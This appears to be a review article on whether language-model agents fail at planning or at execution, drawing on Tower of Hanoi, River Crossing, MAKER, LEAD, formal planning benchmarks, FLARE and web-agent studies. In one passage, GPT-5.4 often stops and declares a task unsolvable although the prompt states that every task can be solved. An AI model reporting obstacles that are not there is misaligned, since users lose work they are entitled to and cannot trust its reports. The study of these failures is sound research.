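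The experiments used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

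Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 began to fail Tower of Hanoi puzzles with around seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room for more.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This surprised the researchers, since following an algorithm should take less work than inventing one, and they took it as further evidence of limited reasoning. Sinha and colleagues conclude instead that the models lacked the ability to keep carrying out the plan, because they had followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong.

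For these two puzzles, the evidence better supports the second interpretation. If the models had collapsed because they lacked an algorithm, supplying one should have helped. Both groups agree that models struggled to carry out known steps, and much of their disagreement is over whether to call that a failure of reasoning. An algorithm leaves the model more to do than the word list in the dictionary task does, because the model still has to work out each move from the rule.

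#### Output limits

Critics also blamed the test. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the models had hit limits on the length of their answers. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But at about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 or 13 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen suggested that they stopped before the limit forced them to.

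Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. With ten disks, which take about 1,000 moves, it came within the first 100. A model that merely cut its answer short would have left moves out rather than made illegal ones, so that explanation doesn't fit the errors.

The errors also don't look like purely random slips at a fixed rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. If every move carried the same risk, puzzle size should not affect how soon the first error comes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with the usual randomness in its choice of words, and it still failed at eight disks when the experimenters removed that randomness.

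In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue had trouble from four disks, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. These experiments adapted the original prompts, whose standard version gives the rules of the puzzle but no algorithm. The model therefore probably had to work out its next moves from a position partway through the solution, so the failures may have involved planning as well as execution.

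#### Unsolvable puzzles

The second criticism was correct. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original experiment counted unsolvable puzzles as model failures. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

The River Crossing result is the best evidence of a planning problem in the dispute. The puzzle takes only eleven moves, too few for small, independent errors to explain near-total failure, and nobody had given the models an algorithm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake in River Crossing could come as early as the fifth move, although it could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. The Apple researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few solutions in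 training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but its failures still didn't depend on the length of the puzzle. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say can require up to 200 correct moves. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. A model that can make 200 correct moves but fails at a much shorter puzzle probably can't find the solution, however reliably it could carry one out.

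#### Missing tools

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Khan and colleagues made a related objection in a separate comment. According to *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025), they argued that the collapse was a failure of execution under test conditions that did not let models work as agents.

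The Apple researchers had excluded tools on purpose. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so the researchers thought a correct program would reveal nothing about a model's understanding. That is a fair objection to treating the programs as evidence that models can devise plans. But it doesn't affect the explanation of the Tower of Hanoi failures, because the model had a plan whether it worked out the algorithm or memorised it. An agent with a terminal could also run the program, so its inability to write out thousands of moves by hand would matter very little.

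### A million steps without an error

MAKER later solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake and without using a program to find the moves. The system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), was built around GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with no thinking mode. Its reliability came from the software around the model, which split the task into single moves and corrected errors before they could affect the next move.

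Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software passed that position to a new call that included none of the earlier conversation, so long contexts and self-conditioning could not build up.

For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had found that the error rate rose from roughly 0.1% to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Discarding these answers also removed many of the cases in which two samples failed on the same move.

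Suppose a single answer is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With one error in a thousand answers and a required lead of three, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, so the chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero. With one error in a hundred, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance of finishing, but a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Very long tasks remain practical because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

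Voting depends on errors falling in different places each time. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never failed twice on the same move. In the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting before the correct answer won. Voting had barely helped in the dictionary experiment, where the history stayed in the model's context. Voting also can't help when the most common answer is wrong, and the non-thinking models in that experiment failed at almost any turn with two or more words.

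Besides supplying the strategy, Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what a single step was, what information each call needed and how to write down the state. They describe automatically finding a good way to divide up a task as an open problem. In most real projects, that division is a large part of the planning. Nobody could list a million correctly sized steps for an unfamiliar project without planning it first. The strategy itself was less help, since it was the one models suggested most often when they weren't given one.

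The result shows that a model can complete long tasks despite unreliable execution if someone can break the task into small steps, the state fits in a short prompt, and repeated samples do not share the same errors.

### Hard steps and the no-recovery problem

Checker Jumping violates the last of those conditions. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy for both puzzles and had them make one move per call, as in MAKER. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it failed on a few moves more than half the time.

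Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the model gets a move right in 40% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time when the vote requires a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. Since each call includes only the current position, the model can't detect earlier mistakes in later calls. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

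An agent that finds some steps hard could easily be mistaken for a poor planner, because it would fail the same task on every attempt. Repeated failure normally suggests a missing plan or missing knowledge, but here the prompt contained the plan. Most of o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping came when it updated the board after choosing a move. It tended to leave out a checker when copying a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The researchers suggest that numbering the checkers might reduce these errors. In Tower of Hanoi, where the disks are already numbered, the model more often chose the wrong move, even though it had the strategy.

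Their remedy, LEAD, uses lookahead. The system samples several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one. The system discards continuations that contradict the move already made and uses the rest to vote on the next move. The extra context can make a hard step much easier. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right in only half of its samples when it started at that move, but in all of them when it started two moves earlier.

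| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | o4-mini, one move per call | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The experimenters ran each condition 50 times. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Using continuations from more than one starting point mattered most. Without them, o4-mini's success rate fell to 4% with 12 checkers and 0% with 13.

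LEAD used many tokens. On the 13-checker puzzle, o4-mini used about 7 million with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with voting and 460,000 with single answers. LEAD catches more errors before accepting a move, but it doesn't provide recovery in the usual sense, because it never reverses a move it has accepted. Lookahead also doesn't start if all the initial samples agree on a wrong answer. To make that less likely, the researchers raised the number of initial samples to 70 on the largest GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 puzzles.

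The two systems also show why it is hard to specify how much context is best. Removing the history stops old errors from affecting new answers, but some history helps the model get past a hard move. GPT-5.2 was sometimes more reliable when it chose how many moves to complete before starting a fresh call, because it then reached some hard moves in the middle of a run instead of starting from them.

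### How far the results reach

These experiments show that models can fail at execution even when given a correct plan. They can't measure how often that happens in ordinary work, because they remove planning from the test. An agent could make many execution errors when it has a plan and still fail most real tasks because it lacks one. River Crossing illustrates this possibility, since the models went wrong within a few moves.

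The tasks are also artificial. A running sum has no confusing error messages, missing permissions or coworkers who change the files. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. They also say their results describe current models and might change with further training.

The dictionary task has one correct total after each word, and MAKER needs one particular move at each step. Most real tasks allow several routes, so votes may be split between two good answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to recognise answers that mean the same thing, but this would not combine votes for two valid approaches that differ in substance.

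Horizon length does not account for self-correction, so it would also understate what an agent can finish in software work, where a failed test often reveals a mistake and the agent can easily try again.

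## Experiments on whether models form good plans

In the dictionary task and MAKER, researchers supplied the plan and tested whether models could carry it out. In tests of plan formation, the model has to find the right steps itself. A program then either checks the steps or carries them out exactly as written, which removes many chances for execution errors.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

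*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. Much of its evidence came from block-stacking problems in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests from the same research group.

In these problems, a hand has to rearrange coloured blocks into certain stacks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 put the yellow block on the table, then the red block, and then placed the orange block on the red one. This took six actions, two more than necessary, because the red block didn't need to move. A program that checked every action against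 the rules still counted the plan as correct because it reached the goal.

Early models rarely planned well. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They later tested six models on 600 block-stacking problems. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus did best, solving 59%, while GPT-4 solved 35%.

The researchers then disguised the problems by replacing the names of actions and objects with misleading words. The rules stayed the same, so an ordinary planning program would have done just as well. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the disguised problems and GPT-4 solved one. With a worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 1.3% and GPT-4 solved 4.3%. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably recalling plans similar to ones in their training text. Misleading names could also make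 it harder for a model to keep track of the blocks as it writes, so the drop does not prove that its earlier successes came from memory.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. In one task, it had to colour a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and moved on to a wrong one. They proposed having language models suggest plans and reliable external programs check them.

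They also distinguished knowing about planning from being able to plan, and their criticism was mainly about the latter. A model can describe how people usually organise a wedding without being able to produce a schedule in which all the bookings fit together. To produce that schedule, it would need to know what each action requires and causes, and combine the actions so that none interferes with another.

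### Frontier models on formal planning problems

The scores from 2024 no longer describe the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with three classical planners, which are search programs in the tradition of STRIPS. Two of the planners had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers created 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, and wrote them in a formal language. The language models had no tools, and a program checked every plan.

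These problems were much harder than PlanBench's block problems, which had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Some of the new ones had up to 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
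| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over the best planner is too small to show that it plans better. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more block problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, which suggests that differences of a few problems can arise by chance. The totals also depend on which domains are included. In Childsnack, where the same pattern of actions repeats, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, a resource-management domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Still, a model that solves 245 of these problems can plan in the sense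 that Kambhampati and colleagues tested.

Replacing the names with random strings still lowers the models' scores, but much less than it used to. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, including the block problems, so memory may have helped there. But its score fell by seven problems in those four domains and by the same number in the four it never recognised. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

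The improvement came with thinking models. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system can't be reasoning in a principled way if it spends the same time on every token, although they excluded prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. A thinking model can spend more tokens on a harder problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

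Some of these successes required reliable execution as well as a good plan. In the block problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This strategy works without much thought about which blocks to move first, but with hundreds of blocks the model has to keep track of them through a very long answer. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps. When a plan is invalid, the model may have chosen a bad strategy or lost track of a block while writing the plan out, and both count as planning failures in the score.

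Some planning researchers still doubt that models can plan reliably. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly. Other models available at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, solved fewer than half of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. In 2026, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, described the best models as limited at long plans and recommended using a classical planner to decide the order in which agents act. The main evidence they cite that models cannot plan is from 2023, before thinking models.

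Classical planners still have important advantages. They usually solve these problems within seconds on a single processor core, and every plan they produce is valid if the problem is described correctly. They are also much better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require.

It is unclear how much these results apply to agents doing real work, because a formal problem states what every action requires and what it changes. An agent moving a database has to find out for itself that a backup command can create an empty file when the disk is full. It could be excellent at combining known actions and still form a bad plan because it doesn't know how the software behaves.

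### Actions that look best at the first step

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind HORIZON) makes a different argument against language models' ability to plan. It claims that step-by-step reasoning amounts to greedy choice. The model picks the action that looks best now without working out the consequences, and by the time they appear it is often too late to go back.

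They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things. To find out where a film's director studied, for example, the agent would start at the film, follow the link to its director, and then the link from the director to a university. They gave the agent part of the graph, which always contained a route to the answer. Every move had a known result, so the agent only had to choose the right links.

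The main diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and compared ways of choosing the agent's next move. Greedy choice took the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far. Lookahead simulated two moves for each candidate and compared the results. The researchers' method, FLARE, simulates further ahead and uses the results to revise its estimate of how good the first move is.

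To measure short-sightedness, the experimenters identified traps, which are first moves that score among the best but lead to a part of the graph from which the answer is unreachable or much further away. In every case, another first move could still lead to the answer.

| Measure | Greedy choice | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
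| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than greedy choice did. Keeping more routes doesn't help if the search uses the same misleading scores to choose them.

The experimenters also forced the first move. All the methods performed equally well after a correct first move, and all of them failed after a trap. Wang and colleagues conclude that bad early choices are the main cause of failure on the longer questions.

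The first half of that result is good evidence about planning. If the methods differ only until someone corrects their first move, lookahead helps by choosing that move better. But the researchers give no figures for the intervention, so we can't tell whether the corrected methods all succeed about 90% of the time, which would make the first move almost the whole problem, or about 50%, which would leave many failures to explain. The second half is less informative because some traps make the answer unreachable by definition, so planning afterwards couldn't help.

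The questions also need few links, typically one or two in one of the two main datasets and two to four in the other. The experiment can show that a model chooses badly when it ignores consequences, but it is weak evidence about tasks with hundreds of steps.

### Why greedy choice can fail by any amount

Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Their Proposition 3.1 needs only two actions.

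Suppose the agent in the database migration can either start the transfer immediately or free up disk space first. It scores the first action at 0.9, because starting the transfer looks like progress, and the second at 0.4. If it starts immediately, the disk fills up and ruins the migration, so it gets no reward. Freeing up space gives no immediate reward either, but the agent can then complete the transfer and get a reward of M, the best possible result. A greedy agent picks the action with the higher score, so it starts the transfer and loses the chance to get M. Since M can be any positive number, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

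Looking one step past the first action solves this problem, because the agent then sees that one choice leads to zero and the other to M. Beam search may not solve it, because an agent that keeps eight options will drop the useful one before seeing where it leads if nine useless ones score higher.

The proof depends on scores that ignore the future. If the agent had learned from experience that starting a transfer on a nearly full disk ends badly, it would give that action a low score, and a greedy choice would be correct. An experienced chess player can likewise choose a good move at a glance. The proposition shows that bad scores can lead to disaster, but only experiments can show whether language models use such scores.

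Lookahead has the same weakness if it stops too early. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can lose at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ times the largest reward available at a single step, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 101 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead could miss 25 such rewards, because each could lie one step beyond what it simulates. An agent that plans can therefore still fail if the consequences that matter lie further ahead than it looks and its scores don't reflect them.

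### What FLARE adds

At each decision, FLARE has the language model propose up to eight actions. It runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each, and the model scores the resulting routes by comparing them with one another. FLARE uses these scores to update its estimate of every action along each route, including the first. It takes only the one proposed action with the best estimate, then plans again from the new position.

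Wang and colleagues tested FLARE with four models and two existing systems for searching knowledge graphs. Compared with greedy choice, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8% on CWQ, the dataset with questions of two to four links. Average accuracy also rose from 78.2% to 89.9% on WebQSP, which has shorter questions, and from 76.5% to 87.8% on GrailQA. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model.

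With more tokens, beam search and simple lookahead levelled off at a lower accuracy than FLARE, so extra computation alone doesn't explain FLARE's gains. A smaller share of FLARE's remaining failures came from bad early moves, and a larger share came from getting stuck in loops or stopping too soon.

FLARE needs a way to simulate actions before taking them. This is easy in a knowledge graph, because following a link always has the same result and does no damage. An agent working on a company's servers would have to predict what a command will do or try it on a copy of the servers. If its predictions are wrong, looking further ahead could make it more confident in a bad plan.

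### Does a thinking model choose greedily?

None of the four models in the knowledge-graph tests was a thinking model. Before acting, a thinking model can write that the transfer will fill the disk and decide to free up space first. Considering the consequences of each action in this way is lookahead, so a model that does it no longer fits the definition of a policy that judges actions only by how they look now.

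Wang and colleagues partly accept this. They say a reasoning policy trained by reinforcement learning can partly look ahead. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE and 61.3% for a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. FLARE's lead over the trained policy amounts to less than one of the 200 tasks. Wang and colleagues object that this training builds planning into the model in advance, so the model can't properly revise early choices during a task. But a thinking model can revise a choice in its reasoning before it acts, and an agent can reconsider after every result.

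Corrêa and colleagues' results also make it hard to believe that the newest models are simply greedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than classical planners built around search, even though it had no search program. A simple repeated strategy may work well in some domains, so the total doesn't show how far ahead the model looks. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, the model solved only 15 of 45 problems, but the classical planners solved only 17 to 22.

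A model that can look ahead doesn't always do so, or do it well. Thinking models, for example, failed short River Crossing puzzles in the Apple experiments. The diagnosis by Wang and colleagues is convincing for small models that choose each step by its immediate appeal. Thinking models can make the same mistake, but their design doesn't force them to.

### A later word chosen in advance

Researchers can also look for planning inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found a counterexample to LeCun's claim that language models can't plan their answers because they write one token at a time.

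The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented words that could end that line, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. The model had therefore chosen an ending in advance and used it to choose the earlier words in the line.

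This shows that a model that writes one word at a time can prepare for a later one, but a model could be very good at choosing rhymes in advance and still be poor at managing a plan that takes days. The rhyme was only a few words away, and nothing could happen in between to make it unsuitable. An agent with a project of several days has to keep its plan through thousands of actions, usually in written notes, and change it when a server fails or a colleague renames a column.

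### Finding a route through 1,665 tools

An agent at work often doesn't know in advance which actions are available. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different group than the original PlanBench, tested ten models on 327 retail tasks in an environment with 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others. For example, one might take the names of a product and a shop and return whether the product is in stock.

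The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has, the information it needs, or both. It can then call a tool it has found, search again, or give its final answer. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 77%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63%, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each solved about 52%, and the two smallest models solved none. Models that solved more tasks searched backwards more often, starting from the information they needed. Two of the weakest made at least 14 forward searches, starting from what they already had, for every backward one, so they kept finding tools they could use without working out which ones would lead to the answer. With only ten models, though, this pattern may just reflect general ability.

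The experimenters also disabled tools to test whether agents could find another route. For example, they might replace a tool that checks a refund's status with one that returns an error message, checks the order's status instead, or reports the refund status as "tuna". At least one working route always remained.

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11% when that route was the longest. The second drop doesn't measure replanning alone, because a longer route also gives more chances for execution errors. Tools that silently returned false values did more damage than tools that returned error messages or had the wrong function. After calling such a tool, GPT-5.4 used the false value in a later call 56% of the time, while no agent ever used an error message that way.

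Liu and colleagues found that most failed runs began well. They examined failures by four models in runs where all the tools worked, and counted a tool call as progress if it produced new information that a correct solution could use. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never progressed again. It often stopped and said that it couldn't find the answer, although the prompt stated that every task was solvable.

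More searching wouldn't necessarily have helped. Before 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have advanced the task. In a test with disabled tools, the experimenters told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. For most models, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points.

These problems have several causes, though Liu and colleagues describe them as planning problems. Passing "tuna" to another tool is a failure of recovery, because the agent hasn't noticed that an earlier step went wrong. GPT-5.4-Mini solved only 3% of tasks, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, so its score is weak evidence of how well it planned. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed almost a quarter of the tasks, even though fewer than 1% of its calls were invalid.

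Choosing an unhelpful tool when a better one is available looks more like bad planning, though memory could also be involved. In 45% of the cases where a useful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier, and agents tended to use whatever they had found most recently. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because after agents had gone off course, a useful tool turned up again in their recent search results 42.5% of the time, and they often still didn't choose it. Giving agents the correct sequence of tools would help separate bad planning from forgetting.

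## Experiments that vary plan and execution in the same task

Supplying a plan, as in the running-sum experiment, shows what an agent still gets wrong when it doesn't have to plan, but not how much its own plan hurt its performance. To measure that, researchers have to run the same tasks with the agent's own plan and with a supplied one, and give each plan to both a weak executor and a strong one.

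### Why planning has no fixed share of the blame

Suppose an agent's own plan is sound for 40% of tasks, while a supplied plan is always sound. A weak executor completes 25% of sound plans and a strong one completes 90%. If no task can succeed without a sound plan, the success rate is the share of plans that are sound multiplied by the share of sound plans the executor completes.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
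|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 10% | 36% |
| Supplied plan | 25% | 90% |

Supplying the plan and using the strong executor together raise success from 10% to 90%, but how much each contributes depends on which the researcher changes first. If she supplies the plan first, success rises to 25% and the strong executor adds the other 65 percentage points, so execution seems to account for most of the gain. If she changes the executor first, it adds only 26 points, and the plan adds the other 54.

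Both calculations are correct. Improving either the plan or the executor helps more when the other is good. Because of this statistical interaction, the share of failures due to planning is not fixed.

Using ratios avoids the problem here, because the supplied plan multiplies the success rate by 2.5 with either executor, and the strong executor multiplies it by 3.6 with either plan. But this works only because planning and execution are independent in the example. A real plan can also make the executor's job easier or mislead the executor, and then the ratios change too.

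### Human plans for web agents

Aghzal and colleagues varied the plan on 104 tasks on live websites. They tested three small models, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model carried out its own plans in ordinary English, its own plans in PDDL, and human plans. PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) is a formal language for stating what each action requires and changes. The human plans came from intermediate goals that experts had marked as necessary for each task. GPT-5 nano turned these goals into written steps, which the researchers corrected by hand.

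GPT-5 nano also compared its own plans with the human ones.

| What happened to each human step | English plans | PDDL plans |
|---|---|---|
| One step in the model's plan matched it | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| The model split it into several steps | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| The model's plan covered part of it | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| The model left it out | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The model rarely left anything out, but it more often added steps. In its English plans, 29.4% of the steps matched nothing in the human plan, as did 15.4% of the steps in its PDDL plans. The model's English plans had 5.5 steps on average, and the human plans had three. The extra detail sometimes helped. When the model split a step that the agent couldn't carry out, the smaller steps worked about 70% of the time.

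Execution was a serious problem for three of the models. With the human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded at 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. GPT-5 nano did worse with its English plans but almost as well with its PDDL plans, so a better plan than its PDDL ones would have added little.

With human plans, runs averaged only about seven actions, so the failures didn't come from small errors accumulating over a very long task. GPT-5 nano completed every step of the plan in 38.5% of tasks. For a three-step plan, that implies each step failed about 27% of the time, if failures were independent.

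Many of the errors came from misunderstanding the page. In one case, an agent that needed to filter for the "Safety department" clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. Of all GPT-5 nano's actions, 34.2% changed nothing and 16.7% took place outside the website it was supposed to use. When it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32.0% of the time. In 10.4% of failures, it got stuck repeating the same action more than three times. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added or used to rank the errors.

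The harness also affected which errors the model made. When the model had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid. When it chose from a numbered list, only 2% were invalid, but it often chose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

Sometimes a different plan might have avoided an execution failure. In one task, the agent had to find deals for the Great Escape park on the Six Flags website. Its PDDL plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The agent tried and failed three times to select the park from a menu. The human plan started by going to the park's own page, which might have made the menu unnecessary.

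The researchers also used GPT-5 nano to judge whether each model's steps and tasks had succeeded, including its own. They checked 50 judgments of each kind and agreed with 82% of those about steps and 86% of those about whole tasks. The 36.4% success rate is therefore approximate, and GPT-5 nano's lead over the other two models may partly reflect how it judged them.

### Training the planner and the executor separately

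Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, came closer to the full crossed design. They trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as a planner, which wrote the high-level steps, and another as an executor, which turned those steps into clicks and typing. To train the planner, they had another model read successful runs and write plans that could have produced them. They then generated 15,000 more plans in the same style. They tested the system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a map service and the code-hosting site GitLab.

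| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

Training the executor added 27 points without a planner but fewer than ten with the best planner. Adding the best planner gained 34 points for the untrained executor but only 17 for the trained one. A good plan partly substituted for a good executor, probably because it left less for the executor to work out. This is the opposite of the invented example, where a good plan made a good executor more valuable.

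The untrained planner reduced the trained executor's success rate from 37.0% to 23.6%. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that this planner didn't know the websites, so its plans confused the executor. A bad plan can therefore be worse than no explicit plan. The comparison is imperfect because the executors in the top row had learned to work without a plan, while the others had learned to follow one.

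Without a planner, nearly doubling the executor's training data raised success by only 0.6 points, or one task out of 165. The researchers therefore thought that plan quality might be more of a bottleneck than execution. The small gain shows that more data of that kind didn't help much, but the executor could still have had room to improve. With the best planner, the same extra data added more than five points, and 46% of tasks still failed.

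Aghzal and colleagues concluded the opposite, that execution was the main bottleneck, but both groups could be right about their own agents. Better plans could add little for GPT-5 nano, whose PDDL plans were already almost as useful as human ones, but a great deal for Llama, whose first plans were poor enough to do harm.

### Whether agents follow their own plans

Researchers can also vary execution by keeping the agent's plan and changing how strictly the software enforces it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) first measured how often agents follow a plan when nothing forces them to. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified (500 real bugs in open-source software).

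Each model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, choosing one action at a time with the plan in its context. A program then checked whether the plan's steps had occurred in order. Other actions could come in between, but a run that missed even one step counted as not following the plan. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
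|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Agents would do worse on this test with longer plans even if they followed them just as carefully, because each extra step is another they could miss. On Mind2Web, the decline is about what it would be if the chance of missing a step were constant. On ALFWorld, it is mostly steeper.

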